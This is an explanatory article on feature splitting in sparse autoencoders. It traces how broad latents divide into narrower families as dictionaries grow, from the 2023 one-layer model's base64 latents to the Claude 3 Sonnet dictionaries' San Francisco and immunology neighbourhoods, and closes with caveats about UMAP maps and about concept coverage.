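# Feature splitting and feature families in million-latent sparse autoencoder dictionaries

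## What a sparse autoencoder dictionary is and how two sizes can be compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It describes that activity using a long list of directions, called a dictionary, with only a few in use at any moment. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Researchers fix the dictionary's length before training. When they train a longer dictionary on the same model, it often has several narrower latents on related subjects in place of one broad latent from the shorter dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, named this feature splitting. They saw it in a single-layer language model, where a longer dictionary had three latents for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) instead of one. Their dictionaries ranged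 from 512 to 131,072 latents. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained dictionaries of up to 16 million on GPT-4.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which later layers use in their computations. A list of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumption behind SAEs, which is that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in this space. Under this assumption, the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. For a French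 sentence about a dog, the sum would include some amount of a "French" direction and a "dog" direction, along with many others.

These directions mostly do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. For example, one neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, since reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

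Sharing dimensions causes few errors as long as features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single dimension, one represented by +1 and the other by −1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently on one token in a hundred, that happens on one token in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

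Superposition in full-sized language models is only inferred, and the evidence from mixed neurons is disputable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, cite the researcher Nick Cammarata's view that neurons which look mixed often detect one coherent pattern. If superposition holds, a layer's width is a poor guide to how many features it carries, so they have to be counted some other way, and SAEs looked like a way to do it.

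### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each latent, called its activation:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets the vector eᵢ and the constant bᵢ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. The decoder assigns each latent a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation:

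x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here c is a constant vector and n is now the dictionary size, the number of latents. This has the same form as the sum of features that the superposition picture assumes, hence the hope that the decoder directions will turn out to be feature directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Claude 3 Sonnet study, trained their SAEs to minimise this loss, averaged over tokens:

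L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets how much extra error is allowed in exchange for less activity. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

An L1 penalty enforces sparsity by penalizing the total amount of activation, so that weak activations end up at exactly zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 study, used a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. With this rule, the loss needs only the reconstruction term, and the remaining activations avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes.

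L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and lower means sparser. A TopK rule sets it directly; under an L1 penalty it follows from λ. L0 need not grow with the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. L0 was about 35 in the smallest and 44 in the largest, so the average latent is active on one token in 22 in the smallest dictionary and on roughly one in 2,200 in the largest. Latents in a bigger dictionary therefore have to be rarer on average, whatever the model is like inside. Rarity alone is not evidence of splitting, which also requires the narrow latents to divide up the tokens on which a particular broad latent is active.

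Dictionary size also overstates how many latents are in use, because some stop activating during training and never recover. Both production studies count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate over 10 million tokens, so a working latent for something rarer than that could also be counted as dead. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 2% of latents were dead at 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore has some 12 million live latents, only about 11 times as many as the smallest, although it is 32 times the size. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. After they changed the initialization and added a loss term that trains dead latents on the leftover error, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead.

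### Measuring whether two latents are alike

The decoder directions of two SAEs trained at the same place in the same model lie in the same space, so one can compare them directly. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a small dictionary has a broad latent, the parent, with direction (1, 0, 0), and a larger dictionary has two narrower latents, its children, with directions near (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, −0.44, 0). All three directions have length 1, up to rounding. Each child has cosine similarity 0.9 with the parent and about 0.62 (0.81 − 0.19) with the other child, so the children resemble the parent more than each other. An unrelated latent with direction (0, 0, 1) has cosine similarity 0 with all three. If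 the activation vector is (0.9, 0.44, 0), the parent can reconstruct the 0.9 but leaves the 0.44 as reconstruction error, while the first child reconstructs the whole vector.

Bricken and colleagues found that latents on similar subjects have small angles between them, which makes the angle a useful measure. But it doesn't reflect when the latents are active. Another way to compare two latents is to check how far they activate on the same tokens and with the same relative strength. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the two comparisons can disagree completely, even between SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or always be active together but have perpendicular directions.

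In their idealised model of a split, the children divide the parent's tokens among themselves, and each writes in exactly the parent's direction. Every pair of latents in the family therefore has a cosine of 1 when compared by direction. When compared by activation, two children of equal weight each score 0.71 against the parent (the square root of one half) and 0 against each other. With ten equal children, each child's score against the parent drops to 0.32, and a researcher who matched latents by activation alone might well miss the relationship. Suvorikova and colleagues also describe a third comparison, based on how the model's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution.

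The two measures seem to agree better in real dictionaries than in the worst case. Leask and colleagues compared their GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the two measures were closely correlated (a coefficient of determination of 0.87). This result comes from one pair of small dictionaries on one small model. Cosine between decoder directions takes much less compute, which matters with millions of latents, but its agreement with activation patterns at that scale is partly an assumption.

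### Four relations between a large dictionary and a small one

A latent in the larger dictionary may be essentially the same as one in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues show such a pair from the same two GPT-2 dictionaries, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Both latents activate strongly on the same text and make similar next tokens more likely.

A latent in the larger dictionary may instead be one piece of a split. In a split, several latents in the larger dictionary have the same nearest neighbour in the smaller one, and together they cover the inputs that activate it. The broad latent is the parent and the narrower ones are its children, as in the example with coordinates above.

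Composition works differently, because the new latent has more than one parent. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them to describe a blue square, while a larger dictionary can have nine, one for each coloured shape, and uses only one. If "blue" points along (1, 0, 0) and "square" along (0, 1, 0), a "blue square" latent points along (0.71, 0.71, 0) and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. The larger dictionary has three more latents but still represents only colours and shapes.

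Finally, a latent may be novel, carrying information that the smaller dictionary lacked. The GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Reconstruction error also supports classing this latent as novel. On tokens where it is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

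Latents don't always fit these labels clearly. One with a cosine of 0.9 could be a child or an old latent whose direction has shifted slightly, and one with a cosine of 0.7 could be a composition or a distant relation. Telling them apart requires knowing how many latents in the larger dictionary share a neighbour, how many neighbours each of them has, and what text activates them. A parent can also remain in the larger dictionary but fail to activate only on the cases that a more specific latent has taken over, which researchers call feature absorption.

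### Latents, features and the idea of a true count

The four relations affect a feature count differently. A repeated latent adds nothing to the count, a novel one shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, and a composition inflates the total. Splits are harder to count because the child latents may correspond to distinctions that the model represents, or they may be arbitrary divisions of a single feature.

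It is important to distinguish features, which belong to the model, from latents, which belong to the dictionary, because many papers call both "features". Shi and colleagues separate three numbers: the width of the activation vector, which is known; the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses; and the number of features, which is unknown. OpenAI chose to give its dictionary 16 million latents, so we can't infer anything about GPT-4 from that number alone.

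There is also no agreed definition of a feature that would settle the third number. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat" and so seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a model has learned but people have not discovered. The third, which they used, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. Zhang and colleagues instead treat a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a latent form a concept whether or not people have a word for it. On that view, it is hard to see why any one way of dividing the inputs would be the true one.

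Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features which an SAE would find if its dictionary size were unlimited. Smaller dictionaries would then represent the same features at lower resolution, and splitting would result from increasing that resolution. Leask and colleagues say that to serve as the basic units of analysis, which they call canonical units, such a set would have to be unique, complete, and made of parts that do not divide further. Increasing dictionary size is not enough to find such a set. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent per token, just by placing latents densely throughout the space, yet contain no information about how the model works.

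This leaves open whether splitting persisted when dictionaries grew to millions of latents on production models or was peculiar to a one-layer model, and whether it ever stops. Latents may stop dividing beyond some dictionary size because each one matches something the model itself represents, or splitting may continue for as long as there is enough computing power to train larger dictionaries.

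## Splitting in the one-layer model of 2023

The 2023 results are the baseline for judging the larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with only one layer. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons then processes each token separately. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection with a lot of code and scientific writing. They then trained their SAEs on the activations of the 512 neurons over 8 billion tokens.

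Six of their dictionaries form a series from 512 to 131,072 latents, all trained with the same L1 coefficient (the λ in the loss above), so differences along the series should come mainly from dictionary size. The team trained each dictionary separately, so a split is a relation that researchers find by comparing two finished dictionaries, and no latent literally divides.

In a one-layer model, only a nearly linear step separates the MLP from the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights therefore gives a good estimate of which tokens that latent makes more likely. The SAE isn't trained on these effects, so they provide an independent check on whether two latents differ in how they affect the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the same near-linearity could make directions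 a better description of this model than of deeper ones. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, has no more latents than the layer has neurons. If the layer holds more features than neurons, a dictionary of that size has to merge some features or leave them out, so broad latents are expected.

### From one base64 latent to three

Base64 encodes data as text using 64 characters, which are the letters, the digits and two symbols. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent seems to activate on every token of base64 strings, and it makes fragments such as "zf" and "Gp" more likely to come next. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three latents that together cover the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

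One of the three activates mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This distinction helps predict the next token because of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so it cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". The token after a single-digit token therefore can't be another digit, even in a random string. The latents' effects on the output fit this explanation. A co-author of the paper who posts as thebasepoint (2023) describes the two latents' predictions as highly correlated apart from ten exceptions, with the digit latent suppressing digits.

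The third latent was harder to explain, because it activated on only some base64 strings. Brian Chen, another co-author, noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAg", which is three spaces in base64, according to thebasepoint. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces make 24 bits, which base64 regroups as 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. Chen then ran the latent's examples through a decoder, and every one came out as readable text, usually code. In the published comparison, the third latent's strongest examples contain strings that decode to ASCII, the standard encoding of English letters and punctuation, while none of the strongest examples for the other two latents do.

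A model could use this distinction too. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, so when base64 encodes ASCII text, the first character in each group of four always comes from the first half of the 64-character alphabet. Encoded images and random data don't follow this pattern.

The three latents have similar decoder directions, but Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder vectors, which determine when each latent activates, are further apart. This lets the SAE distinguish the three cases while producing nearly the same output for each. The letter latent is in effect a general base64 latent that doesn't activate on single digits. The main latent for Arabic script in the same dictionary similarly doesn't activate on the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), and a second Arabic latent activates exactly where the main one doesn't. Both cases resemble what researchers later named feature absorption.

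Some evidence suggests that these pieces are not just accidents of one training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, with its own dictionaries. The letter latent has a counterpart there, and the two latents' activations have a correlation of 0.85. Across the 4,096-latent dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues suggest that poor matches may arise because the dictionaries split the same features differently or because the models learned different features.

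However, base64 is a favourable case. "Towards Monosemanticity" says that the latents it analyses in most detail were chosen because they were easy to analyse, and base64's fixed set of characters allows tests that are not possible for a subject like fantasy games. The paper does not measure what share of the latents in a small dictionary split in this way, so the example shows that meaningful splits exist but not how typical they are.

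### Mathematics and physics

To follow splits across a wider area, Bricken and colleagues needed a measure that could connect a broad latent with a much rarer one. Ordinary cosine similarity between activations is poor at this, as the example of ten equal children showed. They used a masked cosine similarity instead:

mᵢ = Σ fᵢ(t)fⱼ(t) / √(Σ fᵢ(t)² × Σ fⱼ(t)²)

Here fᵢ(t) and fⱼ(t) are the activations of two latents on token t, and the sums run only over tokens on which latent i is active. The researchers also computed this quantity over the tokens on which latent j is active, and kept the larger value. In the earlier example, the parent is active on 100 tokens and each child on 10 of them, always at strength 1. Each child scored only 0.32 against the parent, but the masked value over the child's tokens is 10/√(10 × 10), or 1, because the parent is active on every token where the child is.

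They drew a link between two latents wherever this value exceeded about 0.4, leaving out latents that almost never activate. At 512 latents, three latents covered tokens in technical writing. The larger dictionaries had separate latents for different subjects within technical writing, and for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different noun phrases. Latents at one size could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so some of the narrower latents had more than one parent and the links did not form a tree.

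How strongly the merges suggest that the hierarchy is not a tree depends partly on the threshold. If all activations are equally strong, the measure equals the square root of the share of the rarer latent's tokens on which the other latent is also active. A value of 0.4 then requires an overlap of only 16%. A latent with 80% of its tokens inside one broad latent and 20% inside another would score 0.89 and 0.45, so the graph would show two parents even though one covers most of its tokens. Bricken and colleagues chose the threshold to get a graph small enough to draw that still showed some of the complexity of splitting. They did not present it as a test of whether the hierarchy was a tree.

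Still, there is good reason to expect some real merges. Small dictionaries often have one latent for a token in any context and another for a context with any token, while larger ones have latents for that token in that context. For example, a latent for "the" in physics text has two natural parents, a latent for "the" and a latent for physics. Families like this are closer to a grid of tokens and contexts than to a tree, where each latent has only one parent.

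The narrower latents in this example also change the model's output in more specific ways. In the 512-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose favours general continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a machine learning version favours "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology favours "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory favours "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The favoured words differ between latents and fit each latent's subject, which would not be expected if the split had divided one feature's tokens at random.

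### A hundred latents for "the"

Many of the latents that appear as dictionaries grow respond to a particular token in a particular context. The second-largest dictionary in the series has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". Bricken and colleagues had not expected this, and they found similar groups for "a", "of" and punctuation marks.

*Towards Monosemanticity* also uses splitting to explain why many latents in small dictionaries activate strongly on every occurrence of a single token and on nothing else. One such latent activates on " P" at the start of words that the tokenizer breaks up, such as "Pattern". This latent is puzzling because a model can learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without using its MLP neurons. The paper proposes that the model has many features for " P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output, and that a small dictionary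 can't separate them. Larger dictionaries do contain a variety of narrower " P" latents, though the researchers found these by looking through the dictionaries, not by using the similarity measure.

This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because single-token latents also appear when the model has learned nothing. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what it learned but keeps the same numbers, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. This SAE had even more single-token latents than the one for the trained model, and most of its other latents made little sense. In an automated test, Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The shuffled model's latents had the higher median score because the single-token ones were so easy to describe. Aitchison (2025)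 compared SAEs across a range of Pythia models, a family of open language models, and found that those for randomly initialised versions often had explanation scores and reconstruction quality similar to those for the trained versions.

A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a latent, broad or narrow, matches a feature of the model. The latent's effects on the output are better evidence. When Claude used its explanations to judge which tokens a latent would make more likely, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50% (chance) for the shuffled one. By this standard, the mathematics and physics latents are better supported than " P" as one broad latent.

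### An idealised set of features

Bricken and colleagues explained splitting by conjecturing that there is an idealised set of features, that many of these features lie in tight groups, and that a small dictionary has too few latents to give each member of a group its own.

The conjecture requires features to cluster, whereas in the earlier toy models of superposition, interference pushed features apart until their directions were spread more or less evenly. Bricken and colleagues thought that real features might cluster because they activate together or, more importantly in their view, because they have similar effects. For example, several features for full stops in different kinds of text should each predict a space followed by a capital letter. Each therefore needs to produce a similar pattern of neuron activity, so their directions end up close together. The digit and letter latents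 for base64 fit this account, since they predict nearly the same tokens.

If the conjecture is right, the choice of dictionary size matters less than it seems to. A small dictionary would be a usable summary of the model, and researchers could turn to a larger one when they needed detail, as happened with the base64 latents. But "Towards Monosemanticity" only showed that larger dictionaries were more specific, which one would see whether or not the dictionaries were approaching a fixed set. The paper also raised several other possibilities.

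The SAE itself may create the combinations. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes a local code, which has a separate unit for each combination, from a compositional code, which has separate units for the parts. The "blue square" latent described earlier belongs to a local code, and a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts look like one too. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), the lead author's doctoral thesis, which reprints the study, gives two hypotheses. The model may represent "the" and "physics" separately, with a quirk of the SAE method producing the combined latent. Or the model may really use a local code, at least in part, which the SAE correctly recovers. The first hypothesis is plausible because a local code needs only one active latent where a compositional code needs two, and the L1 penalty favors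 using fewer. If it is correct, better training methods might recover a more compositional set of latents from the same model. Templeton and colleagues list later projects that examined whether SAEs learn composed features.

Bricken and colleagues nevertheless thought the second hypothesis was probably true to some extent. If "the" and "physics" were separate features, their effects on the logits would add up, so a physics context would raise the logit of "Lagrangian" by the same amount after "the" as after "we". To make sharper predictions, a model has to represent the combination. Olah makes the same point more generally. With a local code, a later neuron can use a weighted sum to select black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, which no weighted sum over separate colours and shapes can do. A model might therefore benefit from a local code, but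 the argument does not establish that this model has one for each of the hundred versions of "the".

Olah notes that in a purely local code, a researcher could train a simple linear detector for "red" that works by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on. He doubts that such a network should count as having a "red" feature. By the same reasoning, a broad latent in a small dictionary could be a sum over things that the model represents only separately.

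Another possibility is that some features are not single directions. A property like the angle of a line varies continuously, and a model might represent it along a curve, which is one example of a feature manifold. A dictionary can only approximate a curve with a finite number of directions. If the angles form a full circle and latents divide it equally, 10 latents cover 36 degrees each, and 1,000 cover about a third of a degree each. Every latent would have a clear meaning at every dictionary size, but splitting would never reach a natural end. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this might explain the continued splitting they saw, but they had no direct test of it in the language model. Later researchers did look for manifolds.

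Networks may also divide continuous properties into pieces themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) cites an image model with about ten neurons for curves, each covering a range of orientations. It also reports preliminary signs of the same behaviour in a toy experiment with features arranged around a circle, though some of the effect may have come from a failure of training. If networks do this generally, each piece could count as a feature, and there would be a correct number of features after all.

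### Looking for the right number

In May 2023, a few months before the study appeared, the same Anthropic team had hoped to find that number directly by choosing the dictionary that needs the least information to describe the activations at a given level of accuracy. A longer dictionary takes more information to write down, while sparser activations take less, so the best size should lie where the two balance. The method worked on artificial data. The team compressed sparse vectors with a known number of components into 32 dimensions and tried dictionaries of various sizes, and a plot of error against information bent back sharply at the correct number. The team wrote that a similar bend in real data would be significant evidence for real features.

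By October, Bricken and colleagues had found no convincing sign of a true number of features. On the language model's activations, the total information did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than much sparser ones. Their measure of information was crude, so these results don't rule out a true number, but they left the team without a way to recognise the right dictionary size. The team concluded that the question of the correct number may not be well posed on some accounts of superposition, and that on others such a number exists but missing it does little harm.

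With each increase in dictionary size, the researchers found more latents and rarer ones, which they took as a sign that they had not found all the features of even this small model. Some of the rare latents were highly specific, such as a chain in the larger dictionaries that follows the words of a standard software licence disclaimer, apparently because the model had memorised it. Replacing the MLP's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit to prediction with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072.

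But not all of the 131,072 latents in the largest dictionary are meaningful. Even the 4,096-latent dictionary had 168 that never activated over 100 million tokens and 292 that activated on fewer than one token in a million, and almost none of these very rare latents could be interpreted. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), most latents in the very wide dictionaries were this rare, probably because the L1 penalty had suppressed them before they reached a useful direction. Finding out whether the splitting would continue in larger dictionaries therefore required better training methods as well as more computing power.

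## Splitting and neighbourhoods in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, in May 2024, about eight months after the one-layer results. They posted it to arXiv in May 2026. They mainly wanted to find out whether SAEs work on a production model, and they gave splitting only a few paragraphs. Those paragraphs contain direct examples from dictionaries with millions of latents. The team also measured how common a concept has to be before a dictionary has a latent for it.

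### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained its SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. They recorded it halfway through the model, where they expected to find the more abstract features. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so SAEs trained on it need less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that the model builds across several of them ends up in one place. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders can only guess the number of latents per dimension.

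The three dictionaries, called 1M, 4M and 34M, have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents are active on the average token, and the reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Excluding dead latents, the dictionaries have roughly 1.03 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million latents, so 34M is eight times the size of 4M but has only 4.3 times as many live latents.

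By these figures, the average live latent is active on at most one token in 3,400 in the 1M dictionary and one in 39,000 in the 34M dictionary. As with the GPT-2 dictionaries, finding evidence of splitting therefore requires following particular latents from one dictionary to the next.

The series is also less controlled than the 2023 series. All three dictionaries share an L1 coefficient, but the team tuned the learning rate. The team also chose the number of training steps for the 34M run using scaling laws, formulas that predict the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computing power. The 34M dictionary may therefore differ from the others in how thoroughly its latents were trained, as well as in how many it has.

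### One San Francisco latent becomes eleven

The 1M dictionary has a latent for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found two latents in its place in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. The new latents have decoder directions close to the original's and related but more specific meanings. The same part of the 34M dictionary has latents for particular places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

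| Dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34M | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

This is the same pattern as the base64 split, but in a large model and on an ordinary subject. The San Francisco family grew by a factor of 11 while the number of live latents grew by a factor of about 11.4, so the family's share of live latents stayed roughly the same. If most subjects followed this pattern, larger dictionaries would mostly add detail to subjects that the small one already covered. One family is not enough evidence for that, and one nearby group of latents does not fit the pattern.

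That group concerns earthquakes and contains latents from the 4M and 34M dictionaries. The same neighbourhood of the 1M dictionary has no counterpart, and even the nearest latents there seem unrelated. The earthquake latents are therefore candidates for novel latents, but the evidence is a visual comparison of one neighbourhood. Earthquakes are a common subject, so the 1M dictionary could have an earthquake latent elsewhere, or it could represent earthquakes near San Francisco by combining several latents. Leask and colleagues compared reconstruction errors for their "make sure" latent, but Templeton and colleagues did not do this for earthquake text.

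The evidence for the San Francisco split has a similar gap. The study doesn't report how much of the text that activates the 1M latent also activates at least one of the eleven latents, which is the figure needed to show that the eleven divide up what the original covered. It also doesn't compare how the original and the eleven affect the model's output. A comparison of this kind was the best evidence that the mathematics and physics latents of 2023 were more than arbitrary pieces.

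Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing whether the model uses related latents differently. The team gave Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", set each active latent to zero in turn, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. Latents on closely related subjects can thus have separate uses. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and all five latents come from the 1M dictionary, so none comes from a split that they traced.

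### Neighbourhoods of related latents

The San Francisco latents belong to a larger semantic neighbourhood, a set of latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity to that of a given latent. Templeton and colleagues described three neighbourhoods in detail, drawing on all three dictionaries. The first centres on a 34M latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its closest neighbours are for places in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and latents for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye and the Médoc wine region, are further still. Relatedness falls off gradually, so counting the members of the San Francisco family requires choosing a cut-off.

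The neighbours of an immunology latent in the 1M dictionary form distinct clusters. One concerns weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause them. In one direction from this cluster, the latents concern particular infections such as colds and flu, then immune responses, and then the organs involved. In another direction, they concern the microscopic parts of the immune system and techniques such as vaccination. A separate cluster concerns immunity in the legal and social sense. Legal immunity has little to do with immunity to disease, so closeness between decoder directions may reflect a shared word as well as a shared subject.

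The neighbourhood of a latent for inner conflict in the 1M dictionary has regions with different themes, though they do not form clean clusters. Latents for balancing trade-offs lie near latents for opposing principles and legal conflict, and both groups are some distance from latents for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that features lie in tight groups, each of which a small dictionary covers with one latent. The immunology neighbourhood seems to roughly fit this conjecture. The inner conflict neighbourhood looks more like a continuous range of meanings, which a larger dictionary could divide in many ways. This range could be a feature manifold, and Templeton and colleagues consider manifolds quite plausible. It could also be many separate features with overlapping meanings, and cosine similarity alone can't distinguish the two.

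Latents can also form a family by activating together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the 34M dictionary were:

- the Golden Gate Bridge latent
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages
- one for words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

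The Golden Gate Bridge is both a bridge and a landmark, and neither category contains the other, so its latent has more than one natural parent, like the latent for "the" in physics text. The general latents also stayed active alongside the specific one, so this example does not show feature absorption, in which the general latents would stop firing on inputs that the specific latent covers.

### What a flat map can show

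The study's online maps of the latents use UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. *Understanding UMAP*, by Coenen and Pearce, explains how it works, and Pearce later made the maps for the Sonnet study. The algorithm links each point to its nearest neighbours, with weaker links to those further away, and then arranges the points on the page so that their links match the original ones as closely as possible. The user chooses how many neighbours to consider and how tightly points may be packed.

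On a two-dimensional map, at most three points can all be equally far from one another. If the eleven San Francisco latents were all equally similar, some pairs would still have to appear closer together than others, and a reader could mistake the result for subfamilies.

Coenen and Pearce warn that the relative sizes of clusters on a UMAP plot mean nothing, that the distances between clusters are likely to be meaningless, and that random noise can look clustered. They also found that UMAP blended a dense cluster with the wide, sparse one around it. A tight group of child latents within a broader subject might have this shape, so UMAP could hide the kind of group that a study of splitting looks for. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, found that UMAP actually optimises only for reproducing which points share nearest neighbours. A UMAP plot can therefore suggest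 which latents are close to each other but is a poor guide to how close they are.

Biologists use UMAP to plot the gene activity of single cells, but they disagree about whether such plots are worth making. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that the distortion makes them counterproductive even for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reanalysed the same datasets. They found that a cell's neighbours on the plot were of the same type more than 90% of the time, although fewer than 40% of its ten nearest neighbours on the plot were among its ten nearest in the full data. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses and then checking these against the full data.

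On that advice, the membership of the three neighbourhoods is fairly secure, because Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity between the full decoder directions, but their shapes are less secure. The gap between medical and legal immunity and the smooth path from weak immune systems to organs might both be effects of the layout. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, another paper on single-cell data, reports that UMAP plots can suggest trajectories that do not exist.

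### Which concepts get their own latent

A few neighbourhoods can't show how much of the model's knowledge a dictionary covers, so Templeton and colleagues also took lists of concepts and searched for matching latents. They put a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" into Sonnet and recorded which latents were active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each of the five most active latents, based on the text that activates it. A human judge decided whether any of the five explanations specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

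Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the team found latents in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, and took the missing latents as a sign that the model has many more features than the SAE learned.

The procedure could underestimate or overestimate coverage. It misses a latent that ranks sixth or whose explanation is too vague, and the "Bridge" example shows how easily related latents can fill the first few places. In the Kobe Bryant experiment, the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active across the prompt despite its large effect on the answer. But the procedure also counts a latent for just one part of a concept as a success, which overstates coverage.

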